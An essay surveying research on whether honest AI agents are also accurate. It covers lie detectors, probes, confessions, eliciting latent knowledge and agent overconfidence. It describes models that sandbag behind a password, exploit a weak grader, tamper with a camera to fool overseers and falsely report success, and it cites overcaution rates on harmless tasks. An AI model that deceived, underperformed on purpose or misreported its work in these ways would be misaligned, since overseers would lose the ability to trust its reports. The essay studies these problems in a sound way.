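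Lying differs from ignorance in that a listener can sometimes correct for it. Erik Olsson's rival model allows for a witness who is systematically wrong. If an agent recognised every danger and lied every time, a listener who knew this could reverse its reports to learn which actions were safe. Reversing the reports of an honest agent that can't tell safe actions from dangerous ones wouldn't help.

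Listeners can also learn how reliable the agent is from its reports. Suppose the engineer knows that about 5% of proposed actions are harmful, and the agent calls 100 of them in a row safe. An honest agent that detected every harmful action would produce such a run less than 1% of the time, so she should start to doubt either the agent's honesty or its ability to detect harm, though she can't tell which from the reports alone.

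Agents that are unsure could report harm more often. Bovens and Hartmann usually set a at one half, so an unreliable witness in effect tosses a coin. With ρ = 0.72, the value for c = 0.8 and h = 0.9, the supervisor would then let through only 7 of the 50 harmful actions instead of 14. But the supervisor would also block 133 of the 950 safe actions, and may stop reading the reports after that many false alarms.

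Liu and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off. When they loaded safety instructions into four systems before the agents handled a risky skill, the rate of warnings rose by 29 to 41 percentage points. On 40 harmless skills, however, the agents were overcautious 22.5% of the time, compared with 1.9% when they could choose whether to load the instructions. The researchers wrote the instructions with the benchmark's risk categories in mind, so the gain would probably be smaller elsewhere.

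### When the agent states a probability

So far the agent has said only "safe" or "dangerous". If it states a probability instead, the engineer can weigh the risk against what she stands to gain. Suppose that an action brings a benefit of 1 if it goes well and a loss of 99 if it goes badly (again, illustrative numbers). If p is the probability that it goes badly, the expected gain is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 99 = 1 − 100p,

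so acting pays only if the risk is below 1%. More generally, for a benefit B and a loss L the threshold is B/(B + L).

Now suppose the agent sincerely puts the risk at 0.5%, but actions of this kind go badly 5% of the time. The engineer expects to gain 0.5 and goes ahead. Such actions actually lose her 4 on average, even though the agent told her exactly what it believes and she made the right decision given what it told her.

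Overestimating the risk does much less harm. If the agent said 5% when the true figure was 0.5%, she would hold back and forgo an expected gain of 0.5. Many errors would make no difference. If the agent said 20% when the true figure was 40%, she wouldn't act in either case. An error changes her decision only if it puts the risk on the wrong side of the threshold, and when the loss is large, the threshold is a very small probability.

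Small probabilities are hard to check. Even if the true risk were 5%, the engineer would have about a 60% chance of seeing no failures in ten actions. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, she would need about 300 similar actions without a failure. Few companies will have such a record for rare and drastic actions, where they need it most. Whether agents tend to understate their risks has to be measured.

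### Searching for a plan that looks safe

The formula treats proposed actions as given, but agents search for them. An agent that has to free up disk space might consider deleting the old database, reject that as dangerous, and keep looking until it finds a plan it believes is safe. Because the agent discards the plans it recognises as dangerous, its search favours plans whose dangers it can't see.

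Suppose the agent considers 20 plans, all harmful, and recognizes each as harmful with probability c. If its errors are independent, the probability that it mistakes at least one plan for safe is 1 − c^20. An agent with c = 0.9 ends up with a harmful plan that it sincerely calls safe 88% of the time, and an agent with c = 0.99 does so 18% of the time. If the agent considered only one plan, and reported that it had found no safe way to do the job when it judged that plan harmful, the figures would be 10% and 1%.

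Suppose instead that 2 of the 20 plans are safe, and that an honest agent with c = 0.9 picks at random among those that pass. On average, nearly two harmful plans pass alongside the two safe ones, and the agent's choice is harmful about 41% of the time. In the earlier example of routine work, where only 5% of proposed actions were harmful, the same agent would be wrong about only one in 200 of the actions it called safe. Its detection rate and honesty are the same in both cases, so an engineer who had come to trust its reports on routine jobs would have no warning that they were now much less reliable.

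Agents behave worse when they have no harmless way to do what the user asked. Shang and colleagues wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in whether such a way existed. The most capable models acted unsafely in 5 to 7% of cases when it did and in 27 to 40% when it didn't. Each model wrote only a single next step, so a long search can't explain the gap. Still, the agents were least dependable in the situation where a search through bad plans is most likely.

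Correlated errors make a harmful choice less likely but harder to correct. If all 20 plans rest on the same mistaken assumption, the agent approves either all of them or none, and with c = 0.9 the chance of a harmful choice falls from 88% to 10%. But when the agent does make a harmful choice, asking it for another plan doesn't help, because the next one is just as bad. Asking a second agent that makes the same error doesn't help either.

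James Smith and Robert Winkler described a general version of this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen one will tend to be too high, because a lucky error helps an option to get chosen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write v for true values and e for estimates, let i be the option chosen and j the option that is really best. Then

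e(i) − v(i) ≥ e(i) − v(j) ≥ e(j) − v(j).

The left-hand inequality holds because j is really best, so v(j) is at least v(i). The right-hand inequality holds because i has the highest estimate. Since the estimates are unbiased, the difference on the far right is zero on average, so the disappointment on the far left is zero or more on average.

Smith and Winkler also calculated that, with three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the disappointment averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. With ten options it averages 1.54. It shrinks when the options really do differ, because the highest estimate is then more likely to belong to the best option. It shrinks less than they first calculated, though. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart. Shared errors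 also reduce the disappointment, as with the 20 plans, because they raise or lower every estimate together.

An agent that reports its honest estimate for the plan it has chosen passes this disappointment on to the engineer. Smith and Winkler propose that whoever relies on the estimate adjust it towards what she would have expected beforehand. That removes the bias if her expectations are sound, but Ben-Haim objects that it isn't clear where she would get them. She may have little evidence to base them on when both the agent and the job are unfamiliar.

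Checks have the same problem when an agent can keep trying until it passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied models that write programs repeatedly until one passes a set of tests. Because the tests miss some bugs, some wrong programs pass, and more retries don't make this less likely. When the researchers penalized accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

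*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test. The tests measured performance on ordinary tasks, not safety. After the first rewrite, between 4% and 39% of the proposed changes were real improvements, depending on the setting. When the test had 16 questions and the loop reused them, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the test than on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

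Hu and Tang also show why it is worse to search among mostly bad proposals. Suppose a change makes things worse by an amount e, and the test's error has a standard deviation of e. The test is right on average across all such changes, but it overrates those that pass by about 1.53e on average, because a harmful change can pass only when the error favours it by more than e. Hu and Tang could remove the average bias by scoring the starting and current versions on 64 questions not used in the selection, although a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points.

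## Which honesty-based safety proposals depend on accurate beliefs?

Several AI safety proposals require a system to be honest or to have a similar property. We can test how much each one depends on accurate beliefs by asking whether the orders would have survived if the engineer's company had adopted it before the backup. The agent believed what it reported, so a proposal that only prevents lies would not have saved them.

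### Truthfulness instead of honesty

In 2021, *Truthful AI* considered a rule that AI systems should state only what they believe, but preferred a rule that they should state only what is true, whatever they believe.

A developer who wanted a system that could lie freely might build one whose beliefs nobody can read, so nobody could check whether it was honest. Networks of AI systems add another difficulty. If a company's spokeswoman sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false, we might say the company has lied to us even though she hasn't. A chain of AI systems could mislead people in the same way without any part of it saying something it disbelieves.

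Another reason was that a rule of honesty could make a system's beliefs worse, which the paper calls strategic delusion. Training that rewards an agent for reporting success and penalises it for saying anything it doesn't believe would favour an agent that is easy to convince. When a copying program reports "finished", such an agent believes that everything has been copied, says so sincerely, and passes every honesty check. A developer could also produce false beliefs on purpose, and a sophisticated system might change its own beliefs whenever a falsehood would be useful.

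*Truthful AI* also defines a system as "undeluded" if it believes only what is true. Under the paper's definitions, an honest system is guaranteed to be truthful only if it is undeluded, so the paper is explicit about its dependence on accurate beliefs.

Perfect truthfulness is impossible in practice, so the paper proposes a weaker standard. AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as false. Whoever judges this should consider what information the system had and what AI at the time could do with it. In the paper's view, nobody should face a sanction if the system said something false because its sources misled it.

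Whether the message about the backup was negligent therefore depends on what the agent could see. If it had access to the new server, it could have counted the tables, and the prospect of a penalty would have given its developer a reason to train it to do so. If it could see only the word "finished" and couldn't have known that the program skips tables in use, its mistake was excusable, though the orders are still gone. This seems a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't tell an engineer how much she can rely on a system that has never broken the rule.

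The standard also requires the evaluators, rather than the agent, to have accurate beliefs, so they must be able to find out what is true. This is reasonable to expect when they have time to check a sample of statements, but much harder to achieve when the agent knows more than they do.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider that harder case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions will make the video look good by protecting the diamond, and others by tampering with the camera.

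Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering. It correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the feed no longer reflects what is in the room, and it couldn't do that without representing what happened to the camera. If people could get the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" from this knowledge, they could reject the plan without understanding how the plan works.

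The obvious approach is to train a second part, the reporter, on simple cases where people know the right answer. But two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. The *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would mislead people, and people can't label those cases. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no training method based only on feedback about the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback contains no errors.

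Even if somebody solves this problem and builds a direct translator, it will pass on the predictor's mistakes. The argument that the predictor must know about the tampering covers only facts that affect what the camera shows. If a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy that looks the same on camera, the predictor will get the video right whether or not it has represented the swap, so its success is no evidence that it has. Christiano and colleagues mention a fake diamond among the things the predictor seems to know, and it may well know about one if the swap is a step in its own plan. It has much less reason to keep track of a swap that is not part of the plan and that no sensor records.

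The database agent was in a similar position. A model can learn to predict that the copying program will print "finished" without learning which tables it leaves out. Eliciting everything such a model knew would not have revealed the missing orders.

By presenting their problem as one of eliciting knowledge, Christiano and colleagues limit it to cases where there is some knowledge to elicit. Friedl and colleagues put the requirement into the definition. On their account, a solution has to produce an agent that is both honest and "robustly capable", which means that it chooses the best policy under any change in its environment. In one of their examples, a weather-reporting system learns that a wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A robustly capable system then works out the wind from its other measurements. A system that hadn't learned of the fault could honestly report a calm day during a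 gale. (Friedl and colleagues also prove conditions under which honest answers are true.)

In a talk abstract reproduced on Gerlach's event page *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano makes a larger claim for the approach. He says that eliciting a model's knowledge would go "much of the way" towards deploying powerful AI safely, even if it worked only where there is little doubt about what the model knows. This would be true only if powerful models knew about most of the dangers that matter. It is plausible that a model knows when a plan looks good only because it produces misleading sensor readings, since the model found the plan by predicting what the sensors would show. It is less plausible that a model knows about accidents and side effects, which it can cause without predicting them.

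### Why a lie detector misses honest mistakes

Other researchers try to detect lies in what a system says. A lie detector could, for example, have examined the database agent's message.

1. The agent believes that the backup is complete and writes, "The backup is complete."
2. The detector looks for evidence of what the agent believes. It may put the question to the same model again in a separate conversation, or read the model's internal activity while the model writes.
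3. This evidence shows that the agent believes the backup is complete.
4. The statement matches the belief, so the detector raises no alarm.

The detector compares the agent's statement with its belief but never checks the belief against the new server. If no tables had been missing, the agent would have held the same belief and written the same sentence, and the detector would have given the same result. So even a perfect lie detector can't separate an honest mistake from an honest truth when the agent is equally sure of both. Making the detector more sensitive doesn't help, because it would flag more of each.

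The earlier agent let 14 harmful actions through. A perfect lie detector would have caught only the four that involved lies, because the other ten were honest mistakes.

A lie detector's result depends on what the model believes, which is easy to miss because many detectors seem to be about facts. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) showed a model a transcript of its own conversation and asked whether it contained any factually inaccurate statements. The model could answer only from its own beliefs. A database agent that mistakenly took "finished" to mean "everything copied" would rate its own message as accurate.

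Another method uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of conversations that end with the same sentence. In one pair, the model states that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, once after being told to give accurate information and once after being told to give inaccurate information. The sentence is true both times, so the probe can't learn from this pair to tell true sentences from false ones. At best, it learns to detect what the model believes or what it is trying to do, so it may miss an honest mistake.

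There are three ways a detector might still catch something.

- The agent may know better than its message suggests. Wang and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model generally knows it to be false, even if the model was confused at the moment of writing. An agent that knows perfectly well that the program skips tables in use, but lost sight of this during a long job, would have "lied" in this broad sense, and asking it to look again might bring the error out. Since agents do sometimes lose track of risks that they can describe when asked, such slips may be fairly common.
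- The agent may be unsure. If it privately gives the backup a 60% chance of being complete and writes only "complete", a detector may pick up the doubt.
- The detector may know something that the agent doesn't. A second model with access to the new server could count the tables and contradict the message. But then it would be checking facts, and it would work equally well on lies and honest mistakes.

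### Tests in which the model knows the answer

To measure how well a method catches lies, researchers need false statements that the model knows to be false. Wang and colleagues built five test settings for this purpose. In one, they kept only multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 got right when they asked neutrally and wrong when the user seemed to want the answer for a harmful purpose. In another, they trained a model to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password, and they counted only problems that it solved at least three times in four with the password. Both filters remove questions that the model gets wrong because it doesn't know the answer.

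The password setting shows how hard it is to be sure whether a model believes its wrong answers. Wang and colleagues concede that the model might believe them whenever the password is missing. As evidence against this, they had the model also write the user's next message. The simulated user called the solution wrong after 77% of the incorrect answers and 40% of the correct ones, which is some evidence that the model recognized its errors, but not overwhelming evidence.

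Across the five settings, training on general examples of honest behaviour raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Wang and colleagues measured lie detection by how often a detector scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, where guessing would score 0.5. Asking the model to judge its own statements scored 0.82, and their best method scored 0.88. These results are useful for addressing lies, but we can't use them to estimate how many of an agent's false statements a detector would catch in ordinary use, because the tests exclude honest mistakes as far as possible.

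Wang and colleagues state that genuine errors are not lies. They chose their definition because it covers "exactly those false statements whose falsehood could, in principle, be detected" by someone who has access only to the model. They are thinking of future models that know more than people do. If nobody can check what such a model says against the world, checking it against the model's own beliefs may be the best option left. This is a sensible argument for building lie detectors, but it also implies that they can't help where the model is wrong.

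Casademunt and colleagues studied lies that had not been set up for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers asked two of these models, from the Qwen3 family, 90 questions on such topics. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the models have the knowledge and censor it. Training on honesty data got the models to reveal much of the censored information, which the data can't have taught them because it had nothing to do with those topics. With ten answers to each question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts the researchers were looking for before the training and 73% after it.

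The model may still have been hiding the remaining 27%, or it may never have known them. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it judged answers against a list of facts drawn from another company's model, GPT-4.1 mini, not a record of what the Qwen model knew about each question. The labels in the lie-detection part of the study have the same problem. An answer counted as untruthful if it omitted most of the facts and contradicted at least one, which an ignorant answer could do as easily as a dishonest one. The researchers reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by preferring questions that a model sometimes got right.

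Casademunt and colleagues say in their introduction that they want to study false answers from models that know the truth. In the abstract, however, they describe lie detection as classifying whether a response is false, without mentioning what the model knows. They also suggest that good lie detectors may remove the need for true answers when training models to be honest. That could well be right for honesty. But a developer who had read only the abstract, and hoped to train a model to say true things this way, might end up with one that sincerely states its mistaken beliefs.

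### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for getting a model to report on its own conduct. After the model answers, it receives a further instruction to write a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader rewards the confession for honesty alone, and nothing the model admits can lower its reward for the original answer. OpenAI claims that confessions bring bad behaviour to light so that people can respond, not that they prevent it.

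In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model writes that exact counts are hard to guarantee. It then writes sentences of roughly the right length and puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each, as though it had counted. In its confession, it reports that it did not follow the length instruction. The method works best in cases like this, where the model already has the relevant information and only needs an incentive to report it.

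OpenAI also trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which became less accurate. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, because admitting what it had done was the easiest way to get a good score. This is some evidence that confessions can stay honest while other behaviour deteriorates, although OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

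Suppose the company had asked the database agent for a confession about whether it followed the instruction to move all the customer records. The agent would have answered that it complied fully and cited the word "finished" as evidence. A grader that saw only the agent's work might well have accepted this answer. The agent wouldn't have been concealing a violation, because it didn't know there had been one.

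OpenAI found that when a model broke an instruction and did not confess, it was almost always because the instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. We would expect this if the training worked, since a model that admits more of the violations it knows about will leave a larger share of honest mistakes among those it doesn't admit. Deciding that a model was confused takes some judgment, though, and a model that hid a violation well might look confused too. OpenAI calls such errors "typically benign". The model's intentions may be benign, but a database deleted by mistake is as hard to restore as one deleted deliberately.

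OpenAI's headline figure of 4.4% also needs careful reading. It is the probability, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, that a model broke an instruction and then failed to confess. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not just those in which a model broke an instruction. The share of violations that models failed to confess would therefore be about 9% if they broke an instruction in half of all cases, and 44% if they did so in a tenth. The figure does not measure how often an agent working on an unfamiliar server will do damage without noticing.

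The list of uncertainties may be the most useful part of a confession here, because the engineer could learn from it, without asking, that the agent had not looked at the tables. To report this, the agent would only have needed to notice that it hadn't checked, even if it didn't know that the backup was incomplete.

### Calibration and uncertainty

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants its models to have, treats calibration as part of honesty. The January 2026 version asks Claude to hold degrees of confidence that fit the evidence, to admit when it doesn't know something, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The first of these norms applies to Claude's beliefs themselves, while the last is still about sincerity because it concerns whether what Claude says matches how sure it is. The constitution also treats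 refusing to deceive oneself as part of honesty, and it asks Claude to be especially careful, when working on its own, before concluding that a situation isn't real.

Anthropic recognizes that an honest model can be wrong, and it asks its models to be calibrated. But asking for calibration doesn't guarantee it. A model can try hard to follow the norm and still be 97% confident that "finished" means everything is on the new server, because nothing it has seen suggests otherwise. Whether the norm would have prevented the loss of the orders depends on whether it led the agent to separate what it had seen from what it had inferred.

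In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy called Scientist AI. One component of the system would propose theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would estimate the uncertainty of their outputs, and the system would not pursue goals in the world. It could serve as a guard that estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

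In effect, such a system averages over its theories. If theory i has probability P(i) given the data, then

P(harm) = Σ P(i) × P(harm if theory i is true).

Suppose the system assigns 90% probability to the theory that the copying program copies everything and 10% to the theory that it skips tables in use. If deleting the old database would be harmless under the first theory and certain to cause harm under the second, the overall probability of harm is 10%. An engineer who shouldn't accept a risk above 1% would keep the database. An ordinary honest agent that reported only its best guess would have told her that the backup was complete.

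Bengio and colleagues say that Scientist AI's uncertainty is meant to guard against overconfident predictions, so their proposal doesn't require the system's best guess to be right. It does require the system to consider some theory close to the truth and give it enough weight to affect the answer. If the system never considers that a program might print "finished" without copying everything, it leaves the 10% chance of this out of its estimate and judges the deletion safe. Bengio's related work on bounding harm across several world models tries to be more cautious about such cases. Giving the system no goals doesn't guarantee its honesty either. Friedl and colleagues say that their results about eliciting knowledge also apply to Scientist AI, so feedback alone can't guarantee that such a system will report what it believes.

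### Do these proposals assume accuracy quietly?

Most of these proposals address their reliance on accurate beliefs. *Truthful AI* argues against relying on honesty alone, partly because an honest system can still believe falsehoods and state them. Wang and colleagues exclude genuine errors by definition and explain why. OpenAI reports that its method fails mainly when the model doesn't realise that it has done something wrong. Anthropic asks for calibration in its constitution, and Scientist AI is designed around uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues make knowledge part of the problem they set, but in his talk Christiano makes a stronger claim that depends on an unstated assumption that powerful models will know about the dangers that matter.

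The charge has more force against the short descriptions by which most people will know this work, such as Casademunt and colleagues' abstract and the phrase "truth serum", which both Wang and colleagues and OpenAI use. Wang and colleagues define it as a technique that makes a model truthful "to the best of its own knowledge", but a reader could easily remember the phrase and forget that qualification. OpenAI describes confessions in two ways that would have called for different reports from the database agent. It says at one point that a confession should report what the model actually did, and at another that it explains what the model believes it did.

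A company could likewise leave out this limit when it argues that its agent is safe to deploy. Suppose it reports that, over a month of work, the agent flagged no dangerous actions, a lie detector found its reports sincere, and its confessions disclosed no wrongdoing. All of this could be true of an agent that had spent the month deleting uncopied data because it believed copies existed. Since the same mistaken belief would explain all three results, together they would be little better as evidence than one. The company would also need evidence from outside the agent, such as how many harmful actions the agent recognised in tests where someone else knew which actions were harmful.

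## Do honest agents become accurate as they become more capable?

A developer could still regard honest mistakes as a temporary problem. Companies already have good reason to build agents that understand databases, because customers will abandon an agent that loses their orders. They have less reason to make agents honest, because users may prefer an agent that hides its failures to one that admits them. If agents become more accurate but not more honest as they become more capable, people who want to prevent harm should work on honesty and let commercial progress reduce the honest mistakes.

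Some safety researchers prefer to work on honesty rather than truthfulness because they don't want to hasten dangerous capabilities. Truthfulness combines honesty with accuracy and calibration, and making a system more accurate across the board means making it more capable, so work on honesty is less likely to hasten those capabilities. Their preference is sensible, but it gives up some benefits of work on truthfulness. Truthful systems could help people resist misinformation, and some proposed ways of supervising powerful AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a judge, work only if somebody can establish which claims are true.

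### Larger models know more

The MASK benchmark provides evidence for both halves of the reply. Ren and colleagues compared the accuracy and honesty scores of 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families with the amount of computation used to train each model. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

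The second figure doesn't mean that increasing a model's size makes it more inclined to lie. A small model can score well partly because it has few definite beliefs to contradict, as with Llama 3.2 1B, and this may explain some of the decline. Ren and colleagues think that a model's honesty score depends more on its developer's design choices and later training than on its capability. There is no evidence in the data that models become more honest as they get larger.

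Even accuracy has not always risen with model size. Ren and colleagues note that scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated the misconceptions more often. Still larger models later reversed the trend.

A model can learn the public facts covered by MASK's questions from its training data, but the database agent could not have learned from training data which tables the copying program skipped that afternoon. To extend the reply to agents, we need some reason to think that capable agents will also be right about their own situation.

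### When honest answers are true

Friedl and colleagues offer such a reason in a theorem, but the theorem covers only one of their two football referees. The referee who wrongly suspected his linesmen of taking bribes had all the information he needed, so greater capability would have helped him. It would not have helped the other referee, whose linesmen happened to be wrong that day, because he lacked the information.

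The theorem therefore has two conditions. One is that the agent must be "in a position to correctly guess" the answer. This means that, whatever the agent observes, one answer is the most probable according to the true model of the environment, and that answer is almost always right. Friedl and colleagues prove that this condition holds only if the observations settle the question, so that someone with a perfect model would give the true answer a probability of 1. Linesmen who are right 99% of the time would not meet this standard.

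The agent must also be capable. Friedl and colleagues measure capability by *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible expected score in the same position. The agent's regret must stay below some small number δ in every variation of the environment from a very broad class, including variations not seen in training.

If the observations determine the answer, an agent's best guesses are always correct when δ is below some threshold, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. A sketch of the proof follows.

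1. By an earlier theorem, an agent with regret below δ must have a model of the world whose probabilities are wrong by at most an amount proportional to δ.
2. These errors accumulate when the agent works out the probability of an answer from what it has observed, but the total is still at most Kδ, where K is a constant that depends on the environment.
3. The true model gives the true answer a probability of 1. The agent's own model therefore gives it at least 1 − Kδ, and gives any other answer at most Kδ.
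4. Once Kδ is below one half, the true answer is the most probable one by the agent's own model, and an honest agent will state it.

The constant K can be large, especially when the observation that matters is rare. Suppose the copying program prints a warning when, and only when, it skips a table, which happens once in a thousand copies. Anyone who understands the program and sees the warning can be certain that the backup is incomplete. But suppose the agent believes that the program skips a table in 0.0004 of copies instead of 0.001, and that it gives a false alarm in 0.0006 of complete copies, when in fact it never does. When the agent sees the warning, it calculates that the probability of a skipped table is about 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0006), or 40%, and honestly reports that the backup is complete. Neither of its errors about the program is larger than 0.0006. An agent can be right about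 nearly everything that happens often and still need a much better model to be right about rare events, which include many dangers.

Friedl and colleagues also support the other half of the reply. They prove that if the people or systems grading an agent's answers make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then any agent with the best possible score is dishonest. Such an agent gives the answer that the grader would believe. If the graders had always accepted "finished" as true, a perfectly capable agent that knew about the missing tables would say that the backup was complete.

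### Why competence requires a model of the world

The earlier theorem in step 1 comes from Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can't cope with all sorts of changes in its environment just by relying on habits that happen to work. It must have learned what causes what, because an observer could reconstruct a causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

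A small example shows how such a reconstruction works. An agent bets on whether a backup is complete and wins one point if it is right. Normally 80% of backups are complete. Now somebody sabotages a share q of them and tells the agent how large q is. The agent should bet on "complete" as long as 0.8 × (1 − q) is above 0.5, that is, until q reaches 0.375. An observer who doesn't know the 80% figure can find the q at which the agent changes its bet and calculate 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. A good but imperfect agent may change its bet a little early or late, but if its mistakes never lose it more than 0.02 points on average, the observer's estimate will be between 0.784 and 0.816.

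Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover which variables influence which, and how strongly. If the agent's choices are optimal under every such change, the reconstruction is exact. If the agent has some regret, the error grows in proportion to it, at least while the regret is small. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for choosing well under these changes. The results hold for almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, except those in which the numbers happen to cancel out.

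This is a strong argument against the idea that an agent could be highly competent in a wide range of circumstances while being badly mistaken about all of them. But the reconstruction covers only the variables that affect the agent's score. Suppose developers score an agent on how much disk space it frees, without subtracting points for lost orders. The agent can then do perfectly under every change in its environment without knowing whether the orders exist elsewhere. Side effects that nobody thought to score are among the harms we would most want an honest agent to warn us about, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to know about them.

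### Which assumptions do deployed agents break?

Both theorems need further assumptions, several of which fail for agents in use.

- The agent is never mistaken about what it has observed. This fails when the software around the model drops an earlier result or leaves it out of a summary.
- The agent's model contains the same variables as the world. An agent that has never considered that a table might be "in use" can't give any probability, high or low, to the program's skipping it for that reason. Friedl and colleagues say openly that they set this problem aside.
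- The agent does nearly as well as possible under every change in its environment. Current agents fail at many tasks even when nothing unusual has happened.
- The agent knows what has changed. In the betting example, somebody told it the value of q. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that results of this type treat the agent as choosing a policy for a known situation, and studies agents that have to work out the situation from their own history. Nobody had told the database agent that other processes were using the tables.
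- The agent's decision affects its score but doesn't otherwise change the environment. Answering a question may fit this description, but deleting a database doesn't. Here the theory has been catching up. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* describes extensions to sequences of decisions and to goals that take several steps.

The condition on information may be easier to meet than it seems, because agents can make more observations. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune's discovery in 1846. Astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet. Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the right part of the sky, saw Neptune, and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Similarly, the database agent could have counted the tables on the new server if it had access. We would expect a more capable agent to check more often. The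 theorem leaves out this benefit of capability because it takes the observations as given. But an agent checks only if something makes it doubt its first impression.

The reply could still be right, since agents that roughly meet the assumptions may well have roughly accurate beliefs. Finding out how closely agents meet the assumptions requires measurement.

### Do agents know when they have failed?

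Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared agents' expectations of success with their results. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that typically require changes to several files and come with tests to check each solution. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100. A second agent running on the same model estimated the probability that the attempt would pass the tests. It could read the files but couldn't run anything. The researchers asked for estimates before the attempt, at three points during it, and after it finished.

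| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

The agents were far more prone to overconfidence, the more harmful error, than to underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

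The estimates also barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. Given one of each, picked at random, the assessor rated the successful one higher only 51 to 58% of the time, depending on the model, when guessing would give 50%. Assessors that had seen only the task and the existing code did slightly better than those that had seen the finished solution, although the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the assessor. In one case involving a web browser's dark mode, an assessor that hadn't seen the solution gave a 45% chance of success because it doubted that the agent could identify the right setting without outside documentation. Another assessor, which had seen the solution, gave it an 82% chance, but the solution failed.

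The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers told the assessor to look for bugs before giving its estimate. All three averages moved closer to the truth but were still far too high. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good solutions as for bad ones, so the instruction didn't make the assessor better at telling them apart. For the other two models, the estimates fell further for bad solutions, though with so few tasks this too may be chance. A small change to OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, also failed. One assessor had given it 85%, but its counterpart that was told to look for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that a later step would still leave the new field out of the results.

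Asking three leading models for their opinions didn't help much either, because they often agreed on the wrong answer. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers told the models to look for problems, all three agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

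All of this comes from 100 programming tasks on which the models mostly failed, and Gemini's results include only 22 successes. Kaddour and colleagues didn't study how overconfidence changes with model size, and say their three models show no clear pattern.

Logs of longer jobs show how an agent can hold on to a mistaken belief. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents the starting materials of five published AI research papers, without the papers' own methods, and asked them to beat the existing results. An agent running on GPT-5 did so in one of 15 runs. In that run it also beat the published paper's method, so it had some ability. In another run, an agent wrote that its system was in a "strong state" when the average score was about 17 and the existing method scored 3,395.

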